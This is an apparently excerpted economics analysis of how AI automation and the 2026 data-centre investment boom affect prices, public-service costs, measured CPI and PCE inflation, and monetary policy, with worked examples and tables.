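Here *g* is the share of market tasks that machines do minus the share of public-service tasks that they do. In 2023 data the shares are 53.9% and 22.4%, so *g* is 0.315. Bastani and colleagues assume that a machine initially does an automated task for 20% less than a person, which makes the ratio in brackets 1.25.

In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all market tasks and another 2.5% of public-service tasks. Market production gets cheaper, firms compete for workers, and wages rise by 2.8% relative to the price of market output. The ratio in brackets rises to 1.284 and *g* to 0.34. The relative cost of public services therefore rises by 1.5%, from 1.25^0.315 = 1.073 to 1.284^0.34 = 1.089.

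The same formula gives the result for other rates of automation in public services:

| Extra public-service tasks automated | Cost relative to market output | Cost in hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.1% | −0.6% |
| 2.5% | +1.5% | −1.2% |
| 5% (same as the market sector) | +0.9% | −1.8% |
| 8.4% | 0% | −2.7% |

Public services become relatively more expensive even when they automate as fast as the market sector, because they still use more labour and labour has become more expensive. They would have to automate about 1.7 times as fast to prevent this. But even if they don't automate at all, someone earning the average wage has to work slightly less than before to pay for them.

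The effect on government budgets is larger. If public services expand with demand, the deficit rises by 0.87% of the economy's output. Income shifting from wages to capital, which European governments tax more lightly, accounts for 0.79 percentage points of this, and spending on public services accounts for only 0.09 (the parts don't add exactly because of rounding). The paper is therefore better evidence for a tax problem than for a steep rise in the price of care.

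Several changes to the assumptions would reverse one result or the other:

- If governments kept the quantity of public services fixed, the deficit would fall by 1.54% of output. Voters would have to accept no growth in services while private consumption rose by 17%.
- If public services automated much faster than the market sector, their relative cost would fall, but the deficit would still rise in the scenarios that Bastani and colleagues tested, because still more income would go to lightly taxed capital.
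- If the amount of capital could not grow, wages would fall by 9% to 10% and public services would become cheaper. This would be a poor sort of affordability, since the people using the services would earn less.
- If AI made doctors and teachers more productive without replacing them, both the relative cost and the deficit would fall.

The last case needs only a 2% rise in output per hour among all public service workers. Labour makes up about three-quarters of the cost of these services after the automation in the main scenario, so that rise would cancel the 1.5% increase in relative cost. Doctors in the scribe trial saved 22 minutes a day, which would be more than enough if nurses and teachers saved as much and everyone used the time to treat more patients or teach more students.

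## What has the AI investment boom done to prices so far?

The AI investment boom has so far pushed prices up, including those of some products that had been getting cheaper for decades. Most of the savings from AI are still to come, but companies are already spending heavily on data centres, chips and power for it. PBS's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* puts investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone at $720 billion in 2026, mostly for data centres. That is about 2% of annual US output, though part of the money goes abroad. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* reports that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, counted roughly $1.5 trillion of announced data centre plans.

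### The October figures

In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) also reported a record monthly rise in smartphone prices and a 0.9% rise in electricity prices. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures confirm all three increases, including the one in the title, but each is less dramatic than it sounds.

Prices of computers and peripherals rose 3.8% in August, 1.4% in September and 0.5% in October, or 5.8% over the three months. That is an annual rate of 25% (1.058⁴ ≈ 1.25), but about two-thirds of the increase came in August. At October's pace, prices would rise only about 6% a year.

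Smartphone prices rose a record 1.4% in October, when Apple launched its iPhone Duo. The rise was a record partly because phone prices usually fall after quality adjustment. They had dropped 1.7% in August, so they hardly changed over the three months from August to October. The smartphone index also relies on a small sample, with a typical sampling error of 0.77 percentage points, so the true October change could have been close to zero.

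Seasonally adjusted electricity prices rose 0.9% in October, the largest increase since April. Before adjustment, they fell 0.7%, so households paid slightly less per unit than in September. The adjusted figure rose because prices normally fall by more at that time of year.

Comparisons with a year earlier would be more informative, but most are unavailable for October because a lapse in government funding stopped the Bureau from collecting survey data in October 2025. Gasoline and cars are among the few exceptions. Most yearly comparisons should return with the November figures, due on December 10.

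The next table shows how much prices changed in the year to July, using data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 2. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026), and how much they have changed since. Each item's effect on inflation is based on its weight in the index a year earlier.

| Item | Weight in the CPI | Year to July | Effect on yearly inflation | July to October |
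|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 0.30% | +3.9% | +0.01 points | +5.8% |
| Smartphones | about 0.2% | −10.9% | −0.02 points | +0.1% |
| Software and accessories | 0.03% | +21.2% | +0.01 points | −3.3% |
| Televisions | 0.11% | −0.8% | 0.00 points | +2.8% |
| Electricity | 2.55% | +4.2% | +0.11 points | +0.9% |
| Gasoline | 3.85% | +24.6% | +0.79 points | +14.5% |

The smartphone weight is an estimate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, mobile phones make up about half of a wider category with a weight of 0.4%, and nearly all of them are smartphones.

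Computers, phones, software and televisions together had almost no effect on CPI inflation in the year to July, because cheaper phones cancelled out the increases elsewhere. Overall inflation was 3.4%, and gasoline accounted for far more of it than all the other items in the table combined. A 25% rise in computer prices over a whole year would add only about 0.08 percentage points to CPI inflation.

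### From memory chips to laptops

Memory chips are the main reason computers have become more expensive. Data centres need the same basic kinds of memory as laptops and phones, and manufacturers cannot quickly make more, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

When supply is fixed, a moderate increase in demand can cause a very large increase in price. Suppose AI companies raise the demand for memory by 20%, and buyers are so reluctant to go without it that a 1% higher price reduces purchases by only 0.2%. If manufacturers cannot produce any more, the price has to rise to about two and a half times its original level (1.2^(1/0.2) ≈ 2.5). If they could produce 1% more for each 1% rise in price, the price would rise by only about 16%. In the example of the town with 100 medical appointments, licensing limited supply in the same way that factory capacity does here.

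Actual memory prices have risen even more. A common 8-gigabyte memory module cost an average of about $148 in July 2026, up from $35 a year earlier, according to *高盛：AI或引爆美国通胀，存储暴涨是核心推手* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. JPMorgan Chase, quoted by PBS, expects the cost of some memory chips to rise by as much as 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026. Goldman Sachs finds that the prices of some chips have risen more than tenfold since early 2025, according to 杨's *AI加剧美国通胀？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. These estimates probably cover different kinds of memory.

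At the July module prices, 16 gigabytes of memory cost $296 instead of $70. Adding the extra $226 to a $900 laptop would raise its price by 25%. This estimate is rough because computer manufacturers buy memory in bulk, but 杨 reports that Apple, Microsoft and Dell announced price rises of up to 25%.

These costs took months to reach consumers. Prices charged by American makers of chips and other electronic components rose 26% in the year to April 2026, the fastest rise since records began in 1984, according to *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026). Yet consumer prices for computers were only about 0.4% higher in June 2026 than in July 2025, before rising 9.5% in the four months to October. Existing stocks and long-term supply contracts may explain the delay.

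### Power and construction

Data centres use about 6% of American electricity, and Goldman expects their share to reach 11% by 2030. Their demand raises power prices because utilities have to run expensive power plants more often and build new lines and substations, whose cost they usually spread over many customers. Grid equipment has also become more expensive. O'Trakoun found that prices for switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, were rising at double-digit yearly rates. Engineering services for power projects cost 7.3% more in May than a year earlier, the largest increase since the series began in 2009.

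It is hard to tell how much of the rise in household electricity prices comes from data centres. Electricity prices rose 4.2% in the year to July, only slightly more than consumer prices overall, and household gas prices rose 4.3%. Fuel costs and ordinary grid repairs would have raised bills somewhat even without AI. Data centres probably have a stronger effect on prices where there are many of them, including in parts of the PJM grid, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic and some of the Midwest.

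The evidence on construction pay is mixed. Cook said AI investment is making construction labour more expensive, along with chips, software, electricity and water. *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026), from the Chinese site 金融界, reports that in October Goldman had not yet found such an effect on builders' pay in the states with the most data centre construction, though it estimated that demand for industrial metals was adding about 0.05 points to inflation. If Danco is right that data centres are drawing technicians away from home air conditioners, repair bills should rise too. The CPI does not currently show whether this is happening, because the Bureau published no figure for repairs of household items in July or October.

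### Why software prices jumped

Software prices had fallen about 5% a year for 25 years. Then, between November 2025 and March 2026, the official index rose by about 20%, or 73% at an annual rate. Part of the jump may reflect improvements in the software, which the index does not adjust for.

Some of the price increases are real. In January 2025, Microsoft raised the price of its consumer Office subscription for the first time since launching it in 2013, citing the addition of its AI assistant. Barbarino and colleagues add that cloud computing seems to have become more expensive for software companies, probably because they compete with AI developers for space in data centres.

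Flash drives account for another part of the rise. They are in the same CPI category as software, and prices of the 20 best-selling models rose about 70% from November 2025. Barbarino and colleagues estimate that storage products caused between a tenth and a quarter of the category's increase.

This affects the PCE price index much more than the CPI, because software makes up about 1.2% of the core PCE basket but only 0.035% of the core CPI basket. The PCE software category contains no flash drives, but it used the CPI's software index, so a shortage of memory chips raised the measured price of software. The replacement index due in September 2026 may have changed some of economists' earlier estimates.

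The software index fell 3.3% between July and October, but one quarter is too short to show that its old downward trend is back.

### Tariffs, the Iran war and AI

Oil explains most of the rise in headline inflation. Energy prices rose 14.7% in the year to July and contributed about 1 percentage point of the 3.4% increase in consumer prices. Gasoline prices then rose another 14.5% between July and October, after seasonal adjustment. The Iran war is the obvious cause, though data centres caused some of the rise in electricity bills, which the energy figure includes.

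Core inflation leaves out energy, which makes it easier to compare the effects of tariffs and AI on prices. In *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, Mehrotra and Waugh (2026) studied core PCE inflation, which was 3.3% in July. For each group of goods, they calculated how much tariffs should have raised prices and compared this with how much faster prices were rising than in 2015 to 2019. They left out electronics and software, which had mostly avoided tariffs.

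In December 2025 there was almost no relationship between tariffs on goods and their inflation, but by July 2026 goods with higher tariffs tended to have unusually high inflation. Clothing and footwear inflation rose from 0.3% to 3.5%. Mehrotra and Waugh conclude that tariffs were adding 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to core inflation.

Video and information processing equipment, a group that includes computers and software, makes up 2.4% of core spending. Its prices fell by 6.5% a year before the pandemic but rose by 12.2% in the year to July, a difference of 18.7 points. The group therefore added about 0.45 points more to core inflation than it would have if prices had followed their pre-pandemic trend (0.024 × 18.7 ≈ 0.45). About a third of that effect would have occurred even if prices had merely stopped falling.

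Trade policy is unlikely to have caused this change, because tariffs on electronics are low. Measurement error in software prices could still have contributed, and the method attributes everything unusual about the group to AI.

Estimates of the tariff effect also differ. Mehrotra and Waugh cite an earlier analysis in which Federal Reserve Board staff estimated the effect at 0.8 points in February 2026, at least twice Mehrotra and Waugh's own figure for July. The estimates cover different months and use different methods.

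On Mehrotra and Waugh's figures, AI and tariffs together added 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points to core inflation. That is enough to explain the extra 0.7 points that core goods were contributing compared with before the pandemic. Without AI and tariffs, core inflation would still have been around 2.5% to 2.7%, so the remaining excess over the Fed's 2% target has to come mainly from services, where rents, wages and consumer demand matter more than chip prices.

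### How large is AI's share?

Other estimates are similar in size, partly because their methods are similar. CIBC's *Quantifying the AI hit to US inflation* compared how much computers, software and electricity contributed to inflation with their historical average contribution, and attributed all of the excess to AI. This gave about 0.3 percentage points of total PCE inflation in May, which the bank calls a rough guide. Livewire Markets' *The tech boom is boosting US inflation* also estimates 0.3 points, but for core inflation, and lowers this to between 0.1 and 0.2 after allowing for errors in software prices.

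Goldman's October estimate is about 0.45 points of core PCE inflation, and 金融界 gives a breakdown:

| Source of pressure | Points of core PCE inflation |
|---|---|
| Software and accessories | about 0.20 |
| Computers and other consumer electronics | about 0.15 over the next year |
| Electricity | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Industrial metals | about 0.05 |

Goldman thinks most of the software contribution is measurement error. Only about half of the total is a real effect, according to *高盛：AI需求对美国通胀影响属有意义但温和 料接近高峰估明年回落* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中金在线. Core inflation excludes household electricity bills, so the electricity figure presumably reflects businesses passing on higher power costs.

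It seems reasonable to estimate that the AI investment boom has added around 0.2 percentage points to inflation through the prices of goods and power. That is a small part of 3.3% inflation, but it is unusual for products that used to pull inflation down.

International comparisons also suggest that much of the measured effect comes from how the American index is built. Memory prices have risen worldwide, yet Goldman expected AI to add 0.5 points to core inflation in the United States by the end of 2026 and only about 0.1 points on average in Canada, Australia, Europe, Britain and Japan, according to the Star-Telegram's *Why Goldman Sachs sees an AI inflation problem for Americans*. In Britain, software prices rose 20% in one quarter in early 2025 but added less than 0.04 points to core inflation, because software has a small weight in the index.

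None of these estimates fully includes the effect of the boom on demand. Builders, engineers and chip company shareholders spend some of what they earn from the boom on restaurants, travel and housing. CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026) reports that Austan Goolsbee, who heads the Chicago Fed, said in November that AI investment could be overheating the economy and indirectly raising service prices. This is plausible, since data centre construction is a large new source of spending. The effect is very hard to measure, because restaurant prices, for example, don't show how much of the customers' money came from the boom.

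### Does this contradict the long fall in goods prices?

One year of sharp price increases would reverse only a small part of the long fall in computer prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics computer index, which adjusts for quality, was 34.8 in January 2026, compared with 100 in December 2007, an average fall of almost 6% a year. A 25% rise would take the index to 43.5 and undo just under four years of the average decline.

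The causes also differ. Computers became cheaper because engineers kept finding ways to get more computing and storage out of each chip, and they can still do this. Memory became expensive because demand exceeded what existing factories could make, which presumably raised manufacturers' profit margins. A single rise in markups does not change the long-run trend. The chips in short supply also run AI models whose cost for a given task is still falling fast, so AI can get cheaper while laptops get more expensive.

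The recent price increases weaken a simple version of the original claim, in which the products closest to AI get cheaper. Making a computer takes little labour that AI could save, but it uses a lot of the parts that AI companies want to buy. People who need a new laptop pay more for it, even if they never use AI. Electronics are especially vulnerable because cheap chips had helped bring their prices down so far.

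It is also unclear when memory prices will start falling again. If companies carry out $1.5 trillion of data centre plans, demand for memory could grow as fast as manufacturers can add capacity, and prices could stay high for years. If companies cancel investment plans, the shortage could become a glut, because factories keep producing long after the decision to build them.

### What would show that supply is catching up?

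Memory prices should fall first. If computer prices follow chip prices down as slowly as they followed them up, a drop in memory prices would take several months to reach the CPI. Monthly increases in computer prices have already shrunk from 3.8% to 0.5%, which may be an early sign of relief. But television prices jumped 3.3% in October, their largest rise since August 2021, so pressure on electronics prices has not clearly eased.

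A lower inflation rate would be weaker evidence that the old pattern is returning, because that requires prices to fall, not just rise more slowly. Goldman expects AI's contribution to core inflation to peak at about 0.5 percentage points at the end of 2026 and drop to 0.1 by the end of 2027. That drop could happen without anything getting cheaper. If a laptop goes from $800 to $1,000 and stays there, its yearly inflation rate falls from 25% to zero, but buyers still pay $200 more.

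If memory prices fall, the amount of memory sold would help show why. An increase would probably mean that manufacturers had added capacity, while a decrease would probably mean that AI companies had cut their orders. Laptops would get cheaper in either case, but only new capacity would let the AI build-out continue without another shortage.

Electricity prices will probably take longer to ease. Power plants and transmission lines can take many years to plan and build, and customers keep paying for them long after they open. Falling switchgear prices and shorter waits for grid connections would be encouraging, but household bills could still rise for some time afterward as utilities recover what they have already spent.

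## How would the gap change a measured inflation rate?

A wider gap could raise or lower measured inflation over time, even if prices in each category kept changing at the same rate. If goods make up 40% of spending and get 2.5% cheaper every year, while services make up 60% and get 5% more expensive, inflation is 2% (0.40 × −2.5% + 0.60 × 5%), which is the Fed's target.

That is the rate in the first year. Whether prices would keep changing at those speeds depends on wage growth, but suppose they did for 20 years. The weights would probably still change, and because they add up to 1, the formula needs only one of them:

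inflation = 5% − 7.5% × goods' share of spending

Every 10 percentage points of spending that move from goods to services therefore add 0.75 points to inflation.

### Three baskets after 20 years

How far spending moves depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Each 1% fall in the relative price of goods raises their relative quantity by about σ%, so relative spending on them falls by about (1 − σ)%. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, use the same relationship, which for larger changes becomes:

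new spending ratio = old spending ratio × (new relative price ÷ old relative price)^(1 − σ)

If the rates are continuous, so that they add up over time, goods get cheaper relative to services by 7.5% a year. After 20 years, their relative price is e^(−1.5), or 22%, of what it was. Spending on goods starts at 0.667 times spending on services (0.40 ÷ 0.60). The table ignores any effect of rising incomes.

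| Elasticity | Spending ratio after 20 years | Goods' share | Inflation in year 20 | Average inflation over the 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 × 0.223 = 0.149 | 12.9% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0.667 | 40.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.667 × 0.223^(−0.5) = 1.411 | 58.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

With an elasticity of zero, households buy goods and services in the same proportions whatever they cost. When the relative price of shirts falls to a fifth of its old level, people don't buy more shirts and fewer haircuts, so most of their spending goes to services. Inflation doubles, even though goods are getting cheaper as fast as before.

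With an elasticity of 1, people buy just enough extra goods to keep budget shares constant as goods get cheaper. At 1.5, they buy so much more that goods take up a growing share of the budget, and inflation would reach zero after about 29 years.

The common argument that falling goods prices will lower average inflation depends on how much people shift their purchases toward goods as goods get cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is below 1, goods become a smaller share of spending, so their falling prices lower the average less each year.

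This effect is slow at the rates of price change seen so far. Figures in *Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity* (Gindelsky and Martin, 2025) imply that goods prices in the PCE index rose about 0.9% a year between 2000 and 2023, and service prices about 2.8%. With a gap of 1.9 points instead of 7.5, the changing weights would add less than 0.2 points to inflation over 20 years, even if the elasticity were zero. They would matter a lot only if AI made the gap several times wider.

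### How readily do buyers switch?

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between goods and services are well below 1. *Baumol's Climate Disease* (2023) lists five earlier studies with values from about 0 to 0.5 and uses 0.2 in its own model. But the estimates depend heavily on what counts as a good.

*Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) uses the example of a cotton shirt. Counting by final spending treats the whole price of the shirt as spending on goods. Counting by value added divides the price between the farm that grew the cotton, the factory that made the shirt and the shop that sold it, and the shop's part counts as a service.

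Using American data for 1947 to 2010, Herrendorf and colleagues estimated σ at 0.85 for final spending and 0.002 for value added. A plausible reason for the difference is that a shopper can buy a shirt instead of a theatre ticket, but can't buy more cotton and less shopkeeping in the same shirt.

The CPI weights follow final spending, so Herrendorf and colleagues' estimate of 0.85 seems more relevant here than Duernecker and colleagues' 0.269, which is based on value added. However, Comin and colleagues also used final spending, in American household surveys from 1999 to 2010, and got only 0.20 to 0.33. They compared households that faced different prices in different regions, whereas Herrendorf and colleagues followed national totals over six decades. The 0.85 is also not strictly an elasticity, because the equation behind it has separate terms for the effect of income. It is hard to say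 which estimate is better.

The next table applies these estimates to the 20-year example. The results are approximate because Comin and colleagues, like Herrendorf and colleagues, treated food or farming as a third category.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Inflation in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Herrendorf and colleagues, value added | 0.002 | 4.0% |
| Comin and colleagues, American households | 0.20 to 0.33 | 3.5% to 3.7% |
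| Duernecker and colleagues, value added | 0.269 | 3.6% |
| Comin and colleagues, 39 countries | 0.25 to 0.63 | 2.9% to 3.7% |
| Herrendorf and colleagues, final spending | 0.85 | 2.4% |

All of these put inflation above the 2% it started from. Rising incomes would add a little more, because people spend a larger share of their money on services as they get richer. In household data, Duernecker and colleagues found that 10% more income goes with about 8% more spending on goods and 11% more on services. If real incomes grew by 2% a year for 20 years, this effect alone would lower goods' share of spending from 40% to about 37% and add 0.2 points to inflation. Income seems to have mattered more in the past. In Comin and colleagues' model, income rather than prices accounts for over 73% of the predicted shift in employment between sectors.

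Buyers switch more readily between narrow categories than between broad ones. *Sticker Shocks* (Nechio and Hobijn, 2017) studied changes in value-added tax in 25 European countries, which alter the price of one product relative to others, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 1 between 10 broad categories and 3 between 74 narrow ones. At an elasticity of 3, halving a product's relative price quadruples spending on it relative to its alternatives.

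AI may often compete within such a narrow category. A translation program is a much closer substitute for a translator than a television is for a nurse. If AI services replaced human ones on that scale, the cheaper AI versions would gain weight in the index, and inflation would slow as in the third case. This assumes that statisticians put both versions in the same basket. They don't do so for free chatbots and lawyers.

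### Old baskets and chained indices

A statistical agency also has to notice that spending has shifted. Suppose a household spends $40 on goods and $60 on services, and over the next year goods get 20% cheaper and services 20% more expensive. Last year's basket now costs $32 + $72 = $104, so an index that keeps the old quantities shows inflation of 4%.

If the household still spends $40 on goods and $60 on services, it is buying more goods and fewer services than before. At last year's prices, its new basket would have cost $50 + $50 = $100, the same as it costs now, so an index based on the new quantities shows no inflation.

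The PCE index uses the Fisher formula, which takes the geometric average of the two results and gives √(1.04 × 1.00) ≈ 1.02, or 2%. A chained index repeats this for each period with up-to-date quantities and multiplies the results together.

The main CPI keeps quantities fixed between updates. If an agency never updated them, its index would follow the first row of the 20-year table however shoppers changed their purchases. It would show 4% inflation in year 20 even if an index with current weights showed 2% or 0.6%.

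The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it updated the CPI weights only every 10 to 15 years for the first half-century, then every two years from 2002 and every year from 2023. The weights are now about 24 months old on average, down from 36. The bureau based the weights for the January 2026 index on 2024 spending.

Between updates to the weights, a category's published share changes only because its price changes. Energy's share of the CPI rose from 7.0% in December 2016 to 7.7% in September 2017 because energy prices went up 12%. The calculation doesn't account for whether people drove less. The Bureau warns against reading these shares as current spending patterns and says outdated weights tend to overstate inflation.

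In the 20-year example, if the elasticity is 1 and true inflation is 2%, two-year-old weights give a measured rate of 2.3% and ten-year-old weights give 3.2%. If the elasticity is 0.27, two-year-old weights overstate inflation by less than 0.1 percentage points, because people hardly change what they buy.

Actual errors also reflect consumers switching within goods and within services, such as from beef to chicken. In the year to April 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported inflation of 3.8% on the main CPI and 3.6% on the chained CPI, though it may still revise the chained figure. Gindelsky and Martin estimate that using the CPI's formula in the PCE index would have added 0.14 percentage points a year to PCE inflation between 2000 and 2023.

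The 2027 weights will be less reliable than usual because they will be based on spending in 2025, and the survey is missing data from October and November of that year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to adjust its survey weights to compensate.

### The same prices in two indices

The CPI and the PCE index also weight the categories most in dispute differently. The CPI mostly covers what households pay out of pocket. The PCE index adds what others pay on households' behalf, including care that Medicare, Medicaid and employers' insurance cover, so medical services have more than twice the weight they have in the CPI.

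The weights below are rounded. The housing weights come from PIMCO's *US inflation measures tell two different stories*, and the CPI weight for medical services comes from MishTalk, an economics blog. The PCE weights for goods and medical services are Gindelsky and Martin's averages for 2000 to 2023. Restaurant meals are included in other services in both weight columns, although the CPI officially counts them as goods. The price changes in the last two columns are invented.

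| Category | CPI weight | PCE weight | Rents rise fast | Care rises fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 31% | 33% | −2% | −2% |
| Housing | 34% | 16% | +5% | +2% |
| Medical services | 7% | 16% | +2% | +5% |
| Other services | 28% | 35% | +3% | +3% |
| **CPI inflation** | | | **2.1%** | **1.3%** |
| **PCE inflation** | | | **1.5%** | **1.5%** |

CPI inflation is 0.6 points higher than PCE inflation when rents rise fast, and about 0.3 points lower when medical prices rise fast instead. PCE inflation is the same in both cases because housing and medical services have equal weights in that index.

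Goods have a similar weight in the CPI and PCE indexes, so a further fall in overall goods prices would lower both inflation rates by about the same amount. But if AI reduced the price of medical services by 10%, PCE inflation would be 1.6 points lower for a year and CPI inflation only 0.7 points lower. The Fed targets PCE inflation, so it would see the larger drop, while many patients would notice little change in what they paid themselves.

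AI might also make banking cheaper. Financial services and insurance make up 7.7% of the PCE basket, but part of that category is an estimate of what banks charge implicitly through the difference between the interest they receive and the interest they pay. If AI cut banks' costs, this measured price would fall only if banks narrowed that difference, for example by paying savers more.

Over the long run, the CPI has shown higher inflation than the PCE index. Gindelsky and Martin put average inflation from 2000 to 2023 at 2.54% a year on the CPI and 2.20% on the PCE index. The CPI's formula adds 0.14 points to the difference, and its weights and other details add 0.35. The categories that only one of the indices covers reduce the difference by 0.15 points.

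The order reversed in 2026. CPI inflation was 3.5% in the middle of the year, 0.2 points below PCE inflation, according to Continuum Economics' *Slicing and dicing US inflation*. Core CPI inflation was 2.6%, 0.7 points below core PCE inflation at 3.3%. Continuum attributes such swings largely to the different baskets. The AI boom is part of the reason, since software has a much larger weight in the PCE index. The choice of official index can therefore strengthen or weaken the case that AI is raising inflation.

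### Whose basket?

A household's inflation rate differs from the official one when its spending differs from the average basket. In the first year of the 20-year example, official inflation is 2%, but a family that spends 75% of its budget on services faces 3.1%, and one that spends 45% faces 0.9%.

Published estimates mostly compare households by income. In research versions of the CPI from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, inflation between 2006 and 2023 averaged 2.66% a year for the poorest fifth of households and 2.38% for the richest fifth. By the end of the period, prices had risen about 5% more for the poorest group. The difference was larger for a while after the pandemic. *Did Inflation Affect Households Differently?* (Luduvice, Truss-Williams and Walker, 2025) found that inflation for the poorest fifth was 0.25 to 0.50 percentage points above the headline rate between late 2022 and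 the first half of 2024.

The difference in inflation between the poorest and richest fifths nearly disappears on the PCE index. Gindelsky and Martin found that inflation averaged 2.28% a year for the poorest fifth and 2.21% for the richest. The main reason is that financial services and insurance, whose prices rose 3.4% a year, make up 11.0% of spending by the richest fifth but only 4.5% by the poorest.

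Their figures also suggest that a wider gap between goods and services prices would affect rich and poor about equally. Goods make up 34.4% of spending for the poorest fifth and 31.8% for the richest. Even if services prices rose 7.5 points a year faster than goods prices, inflation would be only 0.2 points higher for the richest fifth than for the poorest. Goods other than food, fuel and cars, such as electronics, clothing and furniture, make up 18.0% of spending for the poorest fifth and 18.8% for the richest. Prices for these goods fell by 0.3% a year.

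The poorest fifth would be more exposed than the richest fifth if medical care in particular got more expensive, because it makes up 18.6% of spending by them or on their behalf, compared with 11.4% for the richest fifth. But public insurance pays for much of this care, so taxpayers would bear part of the cost.

The CPI category called education and communication combines college tuition and child care with phones, internet service and computers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that prices in this category rose by 1.53% a year for the poorest fifth of households, 0.83% for the middle fifth and 1.67% for the richest fifth. This is probably because the poorest fifth includes many students and the richest includes many parents who pay tuition, while households in the middle spend a larger share of their education and communication budget on phones.

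These studies give every group the same price change for each detailed item, so they would not capture faster price rises for poor families buying the same child care. Averages by income also hide differences between families with the same income. Child care prices have risen about 3.7% a year since 2000, compared with about 2.6% for the whole CPI. A family that spent a quarter of its budget on child care, and otherwise faced average price rises, would have had inflation about 0.3 points above the official rate. That difference is as large as the gap between the richest and poorest fifths in the CPI.

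Most families pay for child care for only a few years, so the price matters more to them than how fast it is rising.

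## Could AI cause deflation in the economy as a whole?

In the two-speed economy, output per hour grows by 4% a year in goods and 0.5% in services. If AI raises the goods figure to 8% and wages grow by 5.5%, goods get 2.5% cheaper a year and services 5% more expensive, the rates that gave 2% inflation in the 40/60 basket. Slower wage growth would lower that average, because each price grows at the rate of wages minus productivity:

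inflation = wage growth − (0.40 × productivity growth in goods + 0.60 × productivity growth in services)

The part in brackets is 1.9% a year before AI and 3.5% afterwards.

| | Wage growth | Goods prices | Service prices | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.9% | −0.1% | +3.4% | 2.0% |
| With AI | 5.5% | −2.5% | +5.0% | 2.0% |
| With AI | 3.9% | −4.1% | +3.4% | 0.4% |
| With AI | 2.0% | −6.0% | +1.5% | −1.5% |
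| With AI | 0.5% | −7.5% | 0.0% | −3.0% |

In every row with AI, service prices grow 7.5 percentage points a year faster than goods prices, and an hour's pay buys about 3.5% more of the basket each year. If wages keep growing at their old rate of 3.9%, AI causes disinflation but not deflation. Deflation starts when wage growth drops below 3.5%. For the prices of both goods and services to fall, as McWilliams forecasts, wages would have to grow by less than 0.5% a year, the rate of productivity growth in services.

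The disinflation would also fade as spending moved towards services. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.27, inflation would be back at about 2% after 20 years even if wages still grew by 3.9%.

### How a central bank steers the average

A central bank can influence wages through interest rates. If inflation drops to 0.4%, the bank can lower its policy rate, the short-term interest rate it controls. Households and firms then borrow and spend more, employers compete for workers, and pay rises faster. Once wages grow by 5.5% a year, inflation is back at 2%, even though goods are still getting cheaper.

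Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, uses a standard equation to describe the adjustment:

inflation = λ × cost gap + β × expected inflation

The cost gap is how far firms' production costs, relative to their prices, are from their normal level. λ measures how strongly this gap affects prices, and β is slightly below 1. If AI makes workers 4% more productive before pay and prices have adjusted, the cost gap is −4%. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, inflation would be 0.4 percentage points lower for any given level of expected inflation. As pay catches up with productivity, the gap closes and the effect disappears.

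Interest rates might then have to end up higher than before. The neutral rate is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither stimulates nor restrains spending. In *Economic outlook and supply-side (dis)inflation dynamics*, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Jefferson (2026) gives two reasons why lasting productivity growth would probably raise it. People who expect higher incomes save less, and firms invest more because new equipment earns a better return.

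In the textbook model that Musalem uses, the neutral rate moves in proportion to expected growth. If the neutral rate rose one for one with growth, the increase in average productivity growth from 1.9% to 3.5% would raise it by 1.6 percentage points. A central bank with a 2% inflation target would eventually need a policy rate that much higher than before AI, even though goods prices were falling.

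A temporary productivity boost has the opposite effect. If people expect productivity to slip back after an unusually good year, they save more, which lowers the neutral rate and lets the central bank cut interest rates. AI could therefore justify lower rates if its benefits were brief, but higher rates if they lasted. This weakens the argument that rates should fall because AI will transform the economy for decades.

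### If spending rises before productivity

The timing of the extra spending matters too. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) studied it in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, using a model of the American economy. They work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

They measured how exposed each industry is to AI, using survey answers about whether 10 AI applications can help with each of 52 workplace abilities. Finance and insurance were among the most exposed industries, and farming and transport among the least. In the model, AI raises productivity growth for ten years, with larger increases in more exposed industries, while a central bank sets interest rates by a rule.

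If households and firms do not expect the gains from AI, supply grows before demand. Inflation falls at first, and the central bank cuts its interest rate. As incomes rise, people spend more, inflation picks up, and the central bank raises the rate above its starting level. If people expect the gains, they spend more immediately, and inflation rises from the start.

In the shorter policy paper *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) judged from earlier technologies that the surprise case was more likely. Events in 2026 look more like the case in which people foresee the gains, since memory chips, computers and power have become more expensive while most firms still report no gain in productivity. The BIS model gets the direction of inflation right for this case, but partly for the wrong reason. In the model, people consume more at the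 expense of investment, which takes time to pick up, whereas in 2026 investment has led the boom. In his speech *In Our Time* at the Fed's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Warsh (2026) attributed more than half of the year's growth in business investment to the AI build-out.

AI's effect also depends on which industries it makes more productive. In the working-paper version (2024), the same rise in overall productivity increases output twice as much when it comes from industries that make consumer products as when it comes from those that make investment goods. Prices fall most in the industries whose output grows most, which are not necessarily the ones most exposed to AI at the start.

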